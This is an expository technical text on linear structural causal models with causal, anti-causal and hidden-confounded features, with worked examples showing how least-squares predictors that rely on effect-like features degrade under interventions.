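# Linear causal models with hidden confounders and effects of the label: why predictors that use effect-like features fail under interventions

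## Background: causes, effects, hidden common causes and interventions

A linear structural causal model has a linear equation for each variable in a system, describing how the variable depends on its causes and on random noise. Researchers in statistics, economics and machine learning use such models to work out how a prediction rule will perform after the system changes. The models here contain a label, which is the quantity to predict, and several observed features. Some features help cause the label, some are effects of it, and others vary with it because something unobserved affects both. Ordinary regression uses all these features because they all correlate with the label, so its predictions can be badly wrong when a change in the system breaks some of those correlations.

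Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, cite a finding that models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs relied on spurious factors such as the source of the data rather than on the disease in the lungs. Such a model can predict well only while the source of an image is correlated with the diagnosis.

### A clinic with three features

Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the severity of a patient's lung disease, which is the label Y. It records how much the patient has smoked, how badly the patient coughs, and the level of an inflammation marker in the blood.

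Smoking contributes to the disease, so it is a causal feature, X1. Cough is an anti-causal feature, because the disease produces it. Suppose that some patients have an unrecorded chronic infection that both worsens the lung disease and raises the marker. This infection is a hidden confounder, H. The marker then helps to predict severity, although neither causes the other. Cough and the marker make up the effect-like features, X2.

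Predicting a cause from its effects is very common. The standard example, from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), is a program that reads handwritten digits. The writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the program infers the intended digit from that image.

### Equations and their graph

Measure every variable as a deviation from its average, in convenient units, and let the clinic's patients arise as follows.

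| Variable | Role | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | causal feature | X1 := N₁ |
| Infection | hidden confounder | H := N_H |
| Severity | label | Y := X1 + H + N_Y |
| Cough | effect-like (anti-causal) | S := Y + N_S |
| Marker | effect-like (confounded) | T := H + N_T |

The five noise terms N are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean.) A set of equations like this is called a structural causal model (SCM). The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse.

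Ordinary algebra cannot express the direction from cause to effect. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with an equation of the kind that the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote in the 1920s, in which the level of a symptom equals β times the level of a disease plus other factors. Rearranging the equation can put the disease on the left, and a reader could then conclude that the symptom influences the disease. Wright therefore drew a diagram alongside his equations, with arrows from causes to effects.

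In the graph of an SCM, each variable has an incoming arrow from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. In the clinic, the arrows are X1 → Y, H → Y, Y → S and H → T. The parents of Y are the variables with arrows into it, here smoking and the hidden infection. Cough is a child of Y. A variable's descendants are its children, their children and so on, so the descendants of smoking are severity and cough. Pearl points out that the real assumptions of such a graph are in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow allows for one that may be weak or nil. The clinic's graph has no arrow from cough to severity, which means assuming that coughing does not worsen the disease. Patient records alone could not establish this, however many there were, because the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing the symptom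 would cure the disease.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value. If every patient takes a strong cough suppressant, the equation for cough becomes S := 0, and the arrow from severity to cough disappears. Pearl writes this as do(S = 0).

Other interventions shift a variable's value but leave its causes in place. A new laboratory instrument that reads two units too high changes the marker's equation to T := H + N_T + 2. An intervention can also change a weight or a noise variance. A mild cough medicine might change the equation for cough to S := 0.5Y + N_S, and a winter full of colds might raise the variance of N_S from 1 to 6, so that cough still depends on the disease but is much less strongly correlated with it.

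Observing a value is different from setting it. In the clinic example, severity has variance 3, one unit from each term in its equation. Cough adds one more unit of noise, so its variance is 4, and its covariance with severity is 3. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), patients observed to have cough c have an average severity of 0.75c, which is the covariance divided by the variance of cough, times c. If a drug instead sets everybody's cough to c, average severity stays at 0 for every c, because cough does not appear in the equation for severity or for anything that affects severity.

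| Feature | Average severity among patients observed at c | Average severity after setting every patient to c |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | c | c |
| Cough | 0.75c | 0 |
| Marker | 0.5c | 0 |

A doctor who observes X2 = c learns something about the disease, but setting X2 to c neither reveals anything about the disease nor changes it. For smoking, the two columns agree only because smoking shares no hidden cause with severity in this model. If the infection also led people to smoke less, the observed slope would fall below 1 while the weight in the equation stayed at 1.

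Economists and philosophers have attacked the assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that macroeconomic models had failed at prediction because their equations changed with the policy regime. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected in 2007 that a policy may disturb many other variables, some of which nobody foresaw. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, answers that the fault then lies in the question and not in the model, because whoever asks about a policy has to include its side effects in the description of the intervention. This is logically right, but the user of the model still has the hard task of knowing which equations a change will affect.

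### Environments, risk and least squares

An environment is a setting in which data arise, modelled as an intervention on a shared SCM. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2020) gives the examples of ten countries and of consecutive blocks of time in economic records. He distinguishes the environments in the data from a larger set in which the predictor will have to work, such as all other countries or all future periods. He also requires that an environment neither act directly on the label nor change the mechanism that produces the label from its causes. In the clinic, a cough suppressant meets this requirement, but a new treatment for the lung disease does not, because it acts on the label directly.

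Collect the features into a vector X and consider linear rules that predict Y by wᵀX, a weighted sum of the features with weights w. The risk of a rule in environment e is its mean squared prediction error there:

R_e(w) = E_e[(Y − wᵀX)²].

The worst-case risk of a rule w is the largest value of its risk R_e(w) over a stated set of environments e, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. It depends on the set, since the same rule can have a small worst-case risk when the set allows only mild changes and an infinite one when it allows unlimited changes.

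The least-squares predictor is the linear rule with the smallest risk on the training distribution. Machine-learning papers often call the procedure empirical risk minimization, or ERM, with squared loss. To find the rule, write Σ = E[XXᵀ] for the covariance matrix of the features and ρ = E[XY] for the vector of their covariances with the label, all variables having mean zero. Multiplying out the square gives

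R(w) = E[Y²] − 2wᵀρ + wᵀΣw.

The derivative with respect to w is 2Σw − 2ρ. It vanishes when Σw = ρ, so that

w = Σ⁻¹ρ,

provided Σ has an inverse, which it does unless some feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For the clinic, Σw = ρ comes to three equations in the weights on smoking, cough and marker:

w₁ + w_S = 1

w₁ + 4w_S + w_T = 3

w_S + 2w_T = 1

The solution has weights of 0.4 for smoking, 0.6 for cough and 0.2 for the marker, and its risk is 0.6. A rule that uses smoking alone, with its true weight of 1, has a risk of 2. On the training distribution, the clinic therefore predicts better if it also uses the cough and the marker.

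A unit of smoking adds a full unit of severity, so the weight of 0.4 does not estimate smoking's effect on the disease. The weight is smaller because most of that effect already shows up in the cough, and least squares assigns that part to the cough's weight. Pearl similarly distinguishes the noise in a structural equation from the residual of a regression. The fitting makes the residual uncorrelated with the features, whereas the noise stands for real factors, such as genes or living conditions, and may correlate with anything.

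Dry or smoky air, for example, can shift the cough by an amount δ that differs between environments, so that S := Y + N_S + δ. The least-squares rule's predictions then shift by 0.6δ, so its risk becomes 0.6 + 0.36δ². For shifts of up to 5 units in either direction, its worst-case risk is 9.6. The rule that uses smoking alone has a risk of 2 in all these environments.

### Covariate shift and other shifts

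Covariate shift does not do this kind of damage. It changes the distribution of the features but leaves the relation of the label to the features fixed. The term usually means that the whole conditional distribution of Y given X stays constant. For linear regression, Ahuja and colleagues require only that the conditional mean E[Y | X = x] be the same in every environment, and we use the term in that sense from here on.

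Suppose that smoking becomes rarer, or more uneven, among the clinic's patients. Only the equation for X1 changes. The best weights on smoking, cough and marker are still 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so this is covariate shift, even though two of the three features are effect-like. If a winter of colds instead raises the variance of N_S to 6, the best weights become 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. A given combination of smoking, cough and marker then goes with a different average severity, so the old weights are no longer the best. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives the general condition for covariate shift when a predictor's features include both causes and effects of the label: the environment must have no direct influence on the effects.

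It also matters which features the clinic records. If it recorded cough and nothing else, the slope of severity on cough would be 0.75 at present and about 0.67 in a town where everybody smoked the same amount. A change in smoking that is harmless to the full set of features changes the relation between cough and severity taken alone. Schölkopf and colleagues explain this pattern for a single feature X. If X causes Y, then the distribution of X and the mechanism that turns X into Y are separate parts of nature, and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. If Y causes X, the stable mechanism is P(X | Y), whereas prediction needs P(Y | X). Bayes' rule gives

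P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X),

and so the prediction depends on how common each value of Y is. They add a caution for the easy case too. Even when P(Y | X) stays fixed, a rule learned from finite data may need adjustment, because a simple function that fits well where the training data were dense can fit poorly where the new data lie.

### Where the ideas came from

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo worked out much of this in the 1940s. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield a relation between throttle pressure and top speed that is accurate enough to drive by, but it could break down if any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo said such relations have little "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He contrasted such relations with the laws of friction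 or thermodynamics, which hold for one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

Haavelmo called any relation derived by combining several of the original ones "confluent", and observed that it usually has less autonomy than they do and never more. The clinic's least-squares rule is confluent because its weights mix the equations for severity, cough and marker, so a change to the cough equation alters all three weights. He did not think logic or data alone could identify the autonomous relations. Finding them requires factual knowledge of what might change, and he called it an art.

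A year earlier, Haavelmo had shown how to compute the result of a policy. In his example, a government adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. He rewrote the income equation to include this spending and kept the equations for consumption and investment. According to Pearl, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed in 1960 "wiping out" the equation of the controlled variable, and in the 1990s this became the removal of arrows from a graph and then the do-operator. The distinction between structural weights and regression slopes took much longer to settle. As late as 1992, the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth argued over whether a structural coefficient means anything if it does not match a conditional expectation, and each quoted Haavelmo against the other.

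Haavelmo also linked causes to stable prediction. In modern terms, *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) states that the distribution of a label given its parents is invariant, meaning unchanged, under any interventions on the other variables.

In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) recalls hoping that a classifier built on causal mechanisms would withstand changes in its inputs, then noticing that many classifiers instead predicted causes from effects. The 2012 paper that followed named causal and anti-causal learning, but it considered only one cause and one effect, assumed there was no hidden confounder, and proved no theorems. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and co-authors combined causal features, anti-causal features and hidden confounders in one family of linear models, which Ahuja and colleagues adopted a year later.

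## Writing down the linear model

Ahuja and colleagues write the whole family in two equations. The subscript e marks whatever belongs to one environment:

Y_e := γᵀX1_e + η_eᵀH_e + ε_e

X2_e := α_eY_e + Θ_eH_e + ζ_e

The label Y is a single number. The vector X1 holds the p causal features, X2 holds the q effect-like features, and H holds the s hidden confounders.

| Symbol | Meaning | May it differ between environments? |
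|---|---|---|
| X1 | causal features, mean zero | yes, in its distribution |
| γ | weights of the causal features on the label | no |
| H | independent hidden confounders | no, mean 0 and variance 1 throughout |
| η | weights of the confounders on the label | yes |
| ε | noise in the label, mean zero | yes, in its variance |
| α | weights of the label on the effect-like features | yes |
| Θ | q × s matrix, weights of the confounders on the effect-like features | yes |
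| ζ | noise in the effect-like features, mean zero | yes, in its variance |

In the clinic, γ = η = 1, and the entries of X2 are the cough and the marker, in that order. Severity affects only the cough, so α = (1, 0), and the infection affects only the marker, so Θ = (0, 1).

Fixing the variance of H at 1 loses no generality, but it means that η reflects how much the confounder varies as well as how strong its effect is. Suppose the infection's standard deviation doubles from one town to the next. Because the variance of H is fixed, η and Θ must both double, even though the lungs respond to a given infection exactly as before.

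### The four cases

Write U = ηᵀH + ε for the part of the label that the causal features do not supply. An effect-like feature improves on the causal features only if it carries information about U. To find their covariance, put Y = γᵀX1 + U into the second equation, multiply by U and take the average. The terms with X1 and ζ vanish because both are independent of U, and E[HU] = η, which leaves

Cov(X2, U) = α Var(U) + Θη, with Var(U) = ηᵀη + Var(ε).

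| Case | Condition | X2 becomes | Cov(X2, U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither link | α = 0, Θ = 0 | ζ | 0 |
| Confounder only | α = 0, Θ ≠ 0 | ΘH + ζ | Θη |
| Effect only | α ≠ 0, Θ = 0 | αY + ζ | α Var(U) |
| Both | α ≠ 0, Θ ≠ 0 | αY + ΘH + ζ | α Var(U) + Θη |

If neither link is present, X2 is pure noise and the conditional mean of the label is γᵀX1 in every environment. This is covariate shift, and ordinary regression is safe. If there is only a confounder, X2 is independent of X1 but correlated with the label, like the clinic's marker. If there is only an effect of the label, X2 is also correlated with X1, because X1 affects the label and the label affects X2.

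When both links are present, they can reinforce or offset each other. If α = 1, Var(U) = 2 and Θη = −2, the covariance is zero, and least squares gives X2 no weight even though the label causes it. This cancellation is coincidental, and changing α alone would make the covariance nonzero.

### What the equations take for granted

X1 must be independent of H, because otherwise the regression of Y on X1 would not recover γ. Ahuja and colleagues do not list this among their assumptions and use it only in a step of a proof. In some of the simulations in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues deliberately violate this assumption by letting the hidden variable affect X1 too.

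The two-equation model also assumes that the mean of H is fixed, so its guarantees for the causal predictor do not cover a town where the infection is more common. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulate a label Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε with an unobserved cause C₁ and an observed cause C₂, where C₁, C₂ and ε each have variance 1. If the mean of C₁ shifts by δ, the equation for Y does not change, but the average label at a given C₂ moves from C₂ to C₂ + δ, and the risk of the causal predictor rises from 2 to 2 + δ². A shift in the mean of ζ does not affect the causal predictor, because it changes only X2, to which that predictor gives no weight.

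Zuo and Wang's example also has a feature X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X, which depends directly on the observed cause. The two-equation model has no such arrow from X1 to X2. In the clinic, omitting the arrow means assuming that smoke does not directly cause coughing by irritating the throat.

The mean squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the second moments of the data (the averages of squares and products), so computing its risk doesn't require the data to come from a linear model. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a linear predictor but lets the data arise in any way that has finite second moments. Without a linear causal model, the predictor is no longer automatically linked to causes, and it needs extra invariance conditions before it can be interpreted causally.

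A linear rule can also miss a cause. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y = X², and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. The only invariant linear rule gives X zero weight, although X is the only cause of Y.

### Fixed γ, changing η

The model keeps γ fixed but does not guarantee that there is no intervention on the label. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, give a strict version of that condition, in which the weights of the label's causes and the whole distribution of the label's noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of those causes. They take the fixed noise distribution to mean that nothing intervenes on the label directly.

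Arjovsky and colleagues allow the variance of the label's noise to change within a finite range, provided that the graph has no cycles and the mean of Y given its parents stays the same. They argue that noise levels vary in real problems and that the best prediction from the parents does not depend on the noise level.

A changing η goes further still. H is a parent of Y, and

E[Y | X1, H] = γᵀX1 + ηᵀH

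changes whenever η does. The condition holds only after averaging over H, which gives E[Y | X1] = γᵀX1. So the model keeps the mean label given the *observed* causes and allows the mechanism behind it to change.

Suppose the clinic starts giving a drug that stops the infection from damaging the lungs, so that η falls from 1 to 0. This is an intervention on the disease in the ordinary sense. Smoking has the same effect as before, and the marker still responds to the infection in the same way, but the marker no longer correlates with severity. Putting weight on the marker improved the predictions before the drug, but now it only adds noise.

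Observed data may not show which weight has changed. With one confounder, one confounded feature, and all weights and variances equal to 1, halving η and raising Var(ε) to 1.75 produces the same variances and covariances among X1, X2 and Y as halving Θ and raising Var(ζ) to 1.75. Every linear rule therefore has the same risk after either change. Describing the first change as an intervention on X2 does no harm for prediction, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the drug did to the patients.

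### When the recorded features are mixtures

The two equations assume that each recorded feature is either causal or effect-like. Pixels are neither. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causation presumably happens between the things in front of the camera, and they prove their main theorem for a more general model:

Y_e = γᵀZ1_e + ε_e, X_e = S(Z1_e, Z2_e).

Z1 contains the variables with a stable relation to the label, and ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 may be correlated with Z1 and ε in any way. The researcher sees only X, a linear mixture of Z1 and Z2 given by an unknown matrix S. The model requires that some matrix S̃ recovers Z1 from X, so that S̃X = Z1. The causal predictor is then γᵀS̃X.

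Suppose two instruments give the readings X_a = Z1 + Z2 and X_b = Z1 − Z2. Half their sum is Z1, so the causal predictor is γ(X_a + X_b)/2. Both readings get a non-zero weight, and a method that only keeps some features and drops others cannot find this predictor. With X_a alone, Z1 could not be recovered and the requirement would fail.

The two-equation model is the special case in which S is the identity matrix, Z1 = X1, Z2 = X2, and U is the label's noise. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model includes both kinds of effect-like feature. Z2 is anti-causal if it equals Y plus noise, and it is confounded if a hidden H enters both Z2 and ε. The mixed version also allows Z2 to depend directly on Z1, as when smoke irritates the throat. But S has no subscript e, meaning that it is the same in every environment, so the model does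 not cover a new camera that mixes the same scene differently.

### Rewriting an effect as a confounded feature

Anti-causal and confounded features look like two different problems, but Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, show that one can often be turned into the other. Start with a label and one effect:

Y := γX1 + ε, X2 := aY + ζ.

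Put the first equation into the second and rename ε as H:

Y := γX1 + H, X2 := aγX1 + aH + ζ.

No arrow leaves the label now, and the cough depends instead on smoking and on whatever else worsens the disease. Both versions give the same joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y, and adding a constant to X2 has the same result in both. A "hidden confounder" can therefore be the label's own noise rather than a separate variable such as an infection. The new version still differs from the confounder-only case of the two-equation model, because X2 depends on X1.

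The rewritten equations do not preserve the effects of interventions on the label. In the original equations, a treatment that lowers severity by one unit lowers the cough by *a* units, but in the rewritten ones it does not affect the cough. Christiansen and colleagues therefore exclude direct interventions on Y. A change in the variance of ε, originally a change in the label's noise, becomes a change in a hidden variable that affects both Y and X2.

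Setting X1 alone also becomes a different operation in the form used by Christiansen and colleagues, which expresses all features through H and noise terms. In that form, X2 contains the noise that generates X1 rather than X1 itself. In the original model, if X1 := i, the cough X2 responds through severity. Getting the same distribution in their form requires replacing two equations at once, with X1 := i and X2 := aγi + aH + ζ. This intervention falls outside both classes that they treat as well behaved. They require the rewritten model only to reproduce the training and test distributions, and they do not claim that its other causal implications hold.

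### Two running examples

The *effect example* comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, with a weight a added so that an intervention can change it:

- X1 has variance 10.
- Y := X1 + ε, where ε has variance 10.
- X2 := aY + ζ, where ζ has variance 1, and a = 1 in training.

The *confounder example* is the clinic with no record of coughing:

- X1, H, ε and ζ all have variance 1.
- Y := X1 + H + ε.
- X2 := θH + ζ, where θ = 1 in training.

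All variables have mean zero, and the noise terms, X1 and H are independent of one another. The second moments follow from the equations.

| Quantity | Effect example | In training | Confounder example | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Var(X1) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Var(Y) | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Var(X2) | 20a² + 1 | 21 | θ² + 1 | 2 |
| Cov(X1, X2) | 10a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cov(X1, Y) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
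| Cov(X2, Y) | 20a | 20 | θ | 1 |

In the effect example, the label's correlation in training is about 0.98 with its effect and 0.71 with its cause, so a method that ranked features by correlation would put the effect first. In the confounder example the order is reversed, with correlations of 0.58 for X1 and 0.41 for X2.

### Sorting real features

Training data alone will not show which features come before the label in the causal order and which come after it. Christiansen and colleagues remark that one cannot tell without an instrument, meaning an outside variable that moves the feature and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Sorting the features therefore requires knowing how the data came about, and four questions cover most of what one needs to know.

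1. What exactly is the label: a state of the world, or somebody's record of that state?
2. If someone changed the feature by hand and held the other recorded features fixed, would the label change? If so, the feature belongs in X1.
3. If someone changed the label by hand, would the feature change? If so, it is anti-causal and belongs in X2.
4. If neither would change, does something unrecorded influence both? If so, the feature is confounded and also belongs in X2.

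If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, there is a feedback loop, which the model does not allow. Splitting the variable by date often helps. For example, yesterday's cough may worsen today's disease, and today's disease produces today's cough.

People often skip the question about the label, but it underlies a disagreement about machine learning as a whole. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine-learning tasks involve inferring causes from effects. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a student takes the opposite view. He argues that people look at the pixels and then write down the label, so the pixels cause the label. His friend replies that this argument doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result.

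Each view is right for some labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) suggests distinguishing the cases by asking whether digitally manipulating the image could affect the label. Such a manipulation would change an expert's outline of an organ but not a biopsy result.

The same ambiguity can make an effect look like a cause. *Label leakage unmasked* describes autism screening datasets in which a questionnaire score defines the label and the model also receives the answers as features. Changing an answer can change the recorded label, so by the second question the answers belong in X1. But the answers don't cause autism, and the model only reconstructs the scoring rule. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* finds a similar problem in studies that predict kidney disease from laboratory values that help define it. Such a model may help automate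 classification, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it can predict the disease early.

A cruder mistake is to use a feature recorded after the outcome. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* examines models that predict what will happen during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that staff finalize only after discharge. A model that predicts death in hospital may therefore receive a code for brain death. Such a code cannot cause the outcome, and doctors would not have it when the prediction is made.

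Checking dates does not catch every effect-like feature. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics that a doctor starts for sepsis, which can enter the data before the sepsis label does. The prescription is still effect-like because it depends on the doctor's suspicion of the disease, and a hospital that prescribed more freely would have a different α. Patient ID numbers can be effect-like too. If one source supplies mostly positive cases and another mostly negative ones, and someone numbers the patients one source at a time, a low number can predict disease.

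A confounder belongs in H only if it is unrecorded. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) discusses diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, with age as a confounder. The image features are anti-causal because the disease changes the structure of the brain, and so the image. If the data include age, it belongs in X1 as an observed cause of the disease. Age also alters the brain directly, which requires an arrow from X1 to X2. The two-equation model leaves out this arrow, but the mixed version can include it.

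## Fitting least squares and computing its error after an intervention

Once the features are sorted into causal and effect-like ones, the model's two equations determine the least-squares weights. In the clinic example, finding these weights required solving three equations in three unknowns. A change of variables gives the weights for the whole family of models and shows why effect-like features get any weight.

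### Deriving the weights

Take a single environment and drop the subscript e. With Y = γᵀX1 + U and U = ηᵀH + ε as before, the equation for the effect-like features becomes

X2 = αγᵀX1 + αU + ΘH + ζ.

Only the first term involves X1. Subtract it and call the remainder V:

V = X2 − αγᵀX1 = αU + ΘH + ζ.

V is independent of X1 because H, ε and ζ are. A linear rule with weights w1 and w2 then has the error

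Y − w1ᵀX1 − w2ᵀX2 = [(1 − αᵀw2)γ − w1]ᵀX1 + (U − w2ᵀV).

The two parts on the right are uncorrelated, so the risk is the sum of their variances. Only the part with X1 contains w1, and the choice w1 = (1 − αᵀw2)γ makes it vanish for any w2. What remains is an ordinary regression of U on V. The least-squares weights are therefore

w2 = Cov(V)⁻¹ Cov(V, U)

w1 = (1 − αᵀw2)γ,

and the training error is Var(U) − w2ᵀCov(V, U). The vector Cov(V, U) is the covariance of X2 with U found earlier, α Var(U) + Θη. The inverse exists as long as every effect-like feature has some noise of its own.

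In the clinic, U = H + N_Y has variance 2, and V consists of U + N_S and H + N_T. They have variances 3 and 2 and a covariance of 1, and their covariances with U are 2 and 1. The formula gives w2 = (0.6, 0.2) and w1 = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which matches the earlier solution.

### Why X2 gets weight and X1 can lose it

Least squares gives the effect-like features weight because V reveals part of U, the label's noise. If a patient coughs more than expected from her smoking, something else has probably made her disease worse, so least squares predicts a more severe disease.

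In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call causal features "fully informative" if the other inputs add nothing about the label once the causal features are known, and "partially informative" otherwise. They find that in linear regression, ordinary least squares fails only in the partially informative case, which here means when Cov(V, U) is not zero.

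If the label has no effect on X2, then α = 0 and V is simply X2. The weights become

w1 = γ, w2 = (ΘΘᵀ + D)⁻¹Θη,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the variances of ζ. This is Proposition 2 of *Linear Regression Games*. Ahuja and colleagues prove it by noting that X1 and X2 are then independent, so that the covariance matrix splits into two blocks and each group of features has its own separate regression. The causal features keep their true weights, and the whole error of the rule lies in w2.

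If the label does affect X2, the causal features also get smaller weights, as smoking did in the clinic. A weight of w2 on X2 adds (αᵀw2)γᵀX1 to the prediction, so least squares subtracts the same amount from the X1 term. This multiplies every causal weight by 1 − αᵀw2, so their ratios don't change, and a feature in X1 whose true weight is zero still gets zero.

Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, gives a general formula for the bias that arises when a regression includes variables downstream of a cause. In this model, the bias is found by multiplying each effect-like feature's weight by the effect of the cause on that feature, adding up the products and changing the sign. This gives −(αᵀw2)γ, as above. The single-door criterion, an older rule for reading a regression weight as a direct effect, excludes descendants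 of the outcome for the same reason. In the linear examples in *Factorization of the Partial Covariance in Singly-Connected Path Diagrams* (2020), conditioning on a child of the outcome biases the estimated effect, but conditioning on a child of the cause does not. For example, if the clinic recorded tobacco stains on patients' fingers, including them in the regression would not bias the weight on smoking.

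With no confounding (Θ = 0), the factor has a simple form:

1 − αᵀw2 = 1 / (1 + κ Var(U)), where κ = Σ αₖ² / Var(ζₖ).

The sum κ runs over the effects and measures how precisely they together indicate the label. The training error is Var(U) times the same factor. Adding an effect, or making one more precise, therefore lowers the training error and shrinks the weights of the causes toward zero.

With both links present, the factor need not lie between 0 and 1. Suppose X1, H and ε have variance 1, Y := X1 + H + ε and X2 := Y − 0.5H + ζ, where ζ has variance 0.25. Then the covariance of U and V is 1.5, and so is the variance of V, so least squares gives w2 = 1 and w1 = 0, and the prediction does not use the cause X1. If ζ instead has variance 0.1, the weight on X1 is −0.11, even though raising X1 raises the label.

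If the two links happen to cancel, w2 = 0 and w1 = γ, so least squares gives the causal predictor. No later change to the equation for X2 can then increase the predictor's error.

### The error after an intervention

Now keep the trained weights and change the environment. Primes mark the new quantities. Since w1 = (1 − αᵀw2)γ, the error becomes

[(α − α′)ᵀw2] γᵀX1′ + U′ − w2ᵀV′,

and the risk is

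R′ = [(α − α′)ᵀw2]² Var(γᵀX1′) + Var(U′ − w2ᵀV′).

For the causal predictor, the risk is Var(U′). The formula assumes all means are still zero. If the mean of ζ shifts by δ, the risk rises by (w2ᵀδ)².

The term with γᵀX1′ arises because least squares moved weight from X1 to X2. In training, X2 made up exactly for what X1 had lost, but after α changes it contributes too much or too little. If α stays the same, the term is zero no matter how the distribution of X1 changes, which is why covariate shift does no harm. The other term grows when V′ no longer tracks U′ as V tracked U.

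### The effect example

In training, where a = 1, U = ε has variance 10, as does X1, and V = ε + ζ has variance 11. The weights are

w2 = 10/11 ≈ 0.91, w1 = 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

Arjovsky and colleagues give the same weights for a general noise variance σ² in X1 and Y, with σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect and 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause. With σ² = 10, the training error of least squares is 10 − 100/11 ≈ 0.91. The causal predictor's error is 10, eleven times as large, so anyone comparing them on the training distribution would choose least squares.

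For a different weight a of the label on X2, the error of the fitted rule is (10/11)(1 − a)X1 + (1 − 10a/11)ε − (10/11)ζ. Its mean square is

R(a) = (2000a² − 4200a + 2310) / 121.

At a = 0, where the label no longer affects X2, the error is 19.1. At a = −1 it is 70.3, which is much worse than predicting zero for everybody, since the label's variance is only 20. Yet X2 is as informative at a = −1 as it was in training, because only the sign of its relation to the label has changed. A rule fitted to the new data would again have an error of 0.91.

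Least squares tolerates moderate changes. It has lower error than the causal predictor when R(a) < 10, which simplifies to 20a² − 42a + 11 < 0 and holds for a between about 0.31 and 1.79. The effect can therefore lose two thirds of its strength before the causal predictor becomes the better choice. Least squares also tolerates added noise, since with a = 1 the variance of ζ must rise from 1 to 12 before the two predictors have equal error.

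If an intervention sets X2 to a constant c, the error is (10/11)X1 + ε − (10/11)c, with mean square

(1000/121) + 10 + (100/121)c² ≈ 18.3 + 0.83c².

Even at c = 0, the average value of X2, the error is almost double that of the causal predictor, because X1 has a weight of only 0.09 and the rest of its contribution is now missing. Once c exceeds about 1.45, least squares does worse than always predicting zero. The standard deviation of X2 in training was 4.6, so a value of 1.45 is not extreme. The error grows without limit as c grows. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues observe that this happens whenever a predictor gives non-zero weight to a feature such as the label plus noise.

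### The confounder example

Here X1, H, ε and ζ all have variance 1. In training, U = H + ε and V = X2 = H + ζ, which has variance 2 and covariance 1 with U. The weights are

w1 = 1, w2 = 0.5.

For a general weight θ of the confounder on X2, the error is (1 − θ/2)H + ε − ζ/2, so

R(θ) = (1 − θ/2)² + 1.25.

This gives a mean squared error of 1.5 in training, 2.25 at θ = 0 and 3.5 at θ = −1. If an intervention sets X2 to c, the error is H + ε − c/2, and its mean square is 2 + c²/4. The causal predictor's mean squared error is 2 in all these cases.

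The table compares the two examples. "Refitted" is the smallest error any linear rule can reach in the new environment. The causal predictor's error is 10 in every row for the effect example and 2 in every row for the confounder example.

| Change to X2 | Effect example: least squares | Effect example: refitted | Confounder example: least squares | Confounder example: refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
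| None (training) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a or θ = 2 | 15.8 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| a or θ = 0 | 19.1 | 10 | 2.25 | 2 |
| a or θ = −1 | 70.3 | 0.91 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| X2 := c | 18.3 + 0.83c² | 10 | 2 + 0.25c² | 2 |

Interventions do less harm in the confounder example, partly because X2 was less useful to begin with and partly because X1 keeps its full weight. Setting X2 to 0 gives an error no higher than the causal predictor's. Doubling the link between the confounder and X2 lowers the error, because X2 then follows the confounder more closely and the old weight of 0.5 is still nearly right. In the effect example, doubling the link raises the error to 15.8, because X2 then brings in the contribution of X1 twice over.

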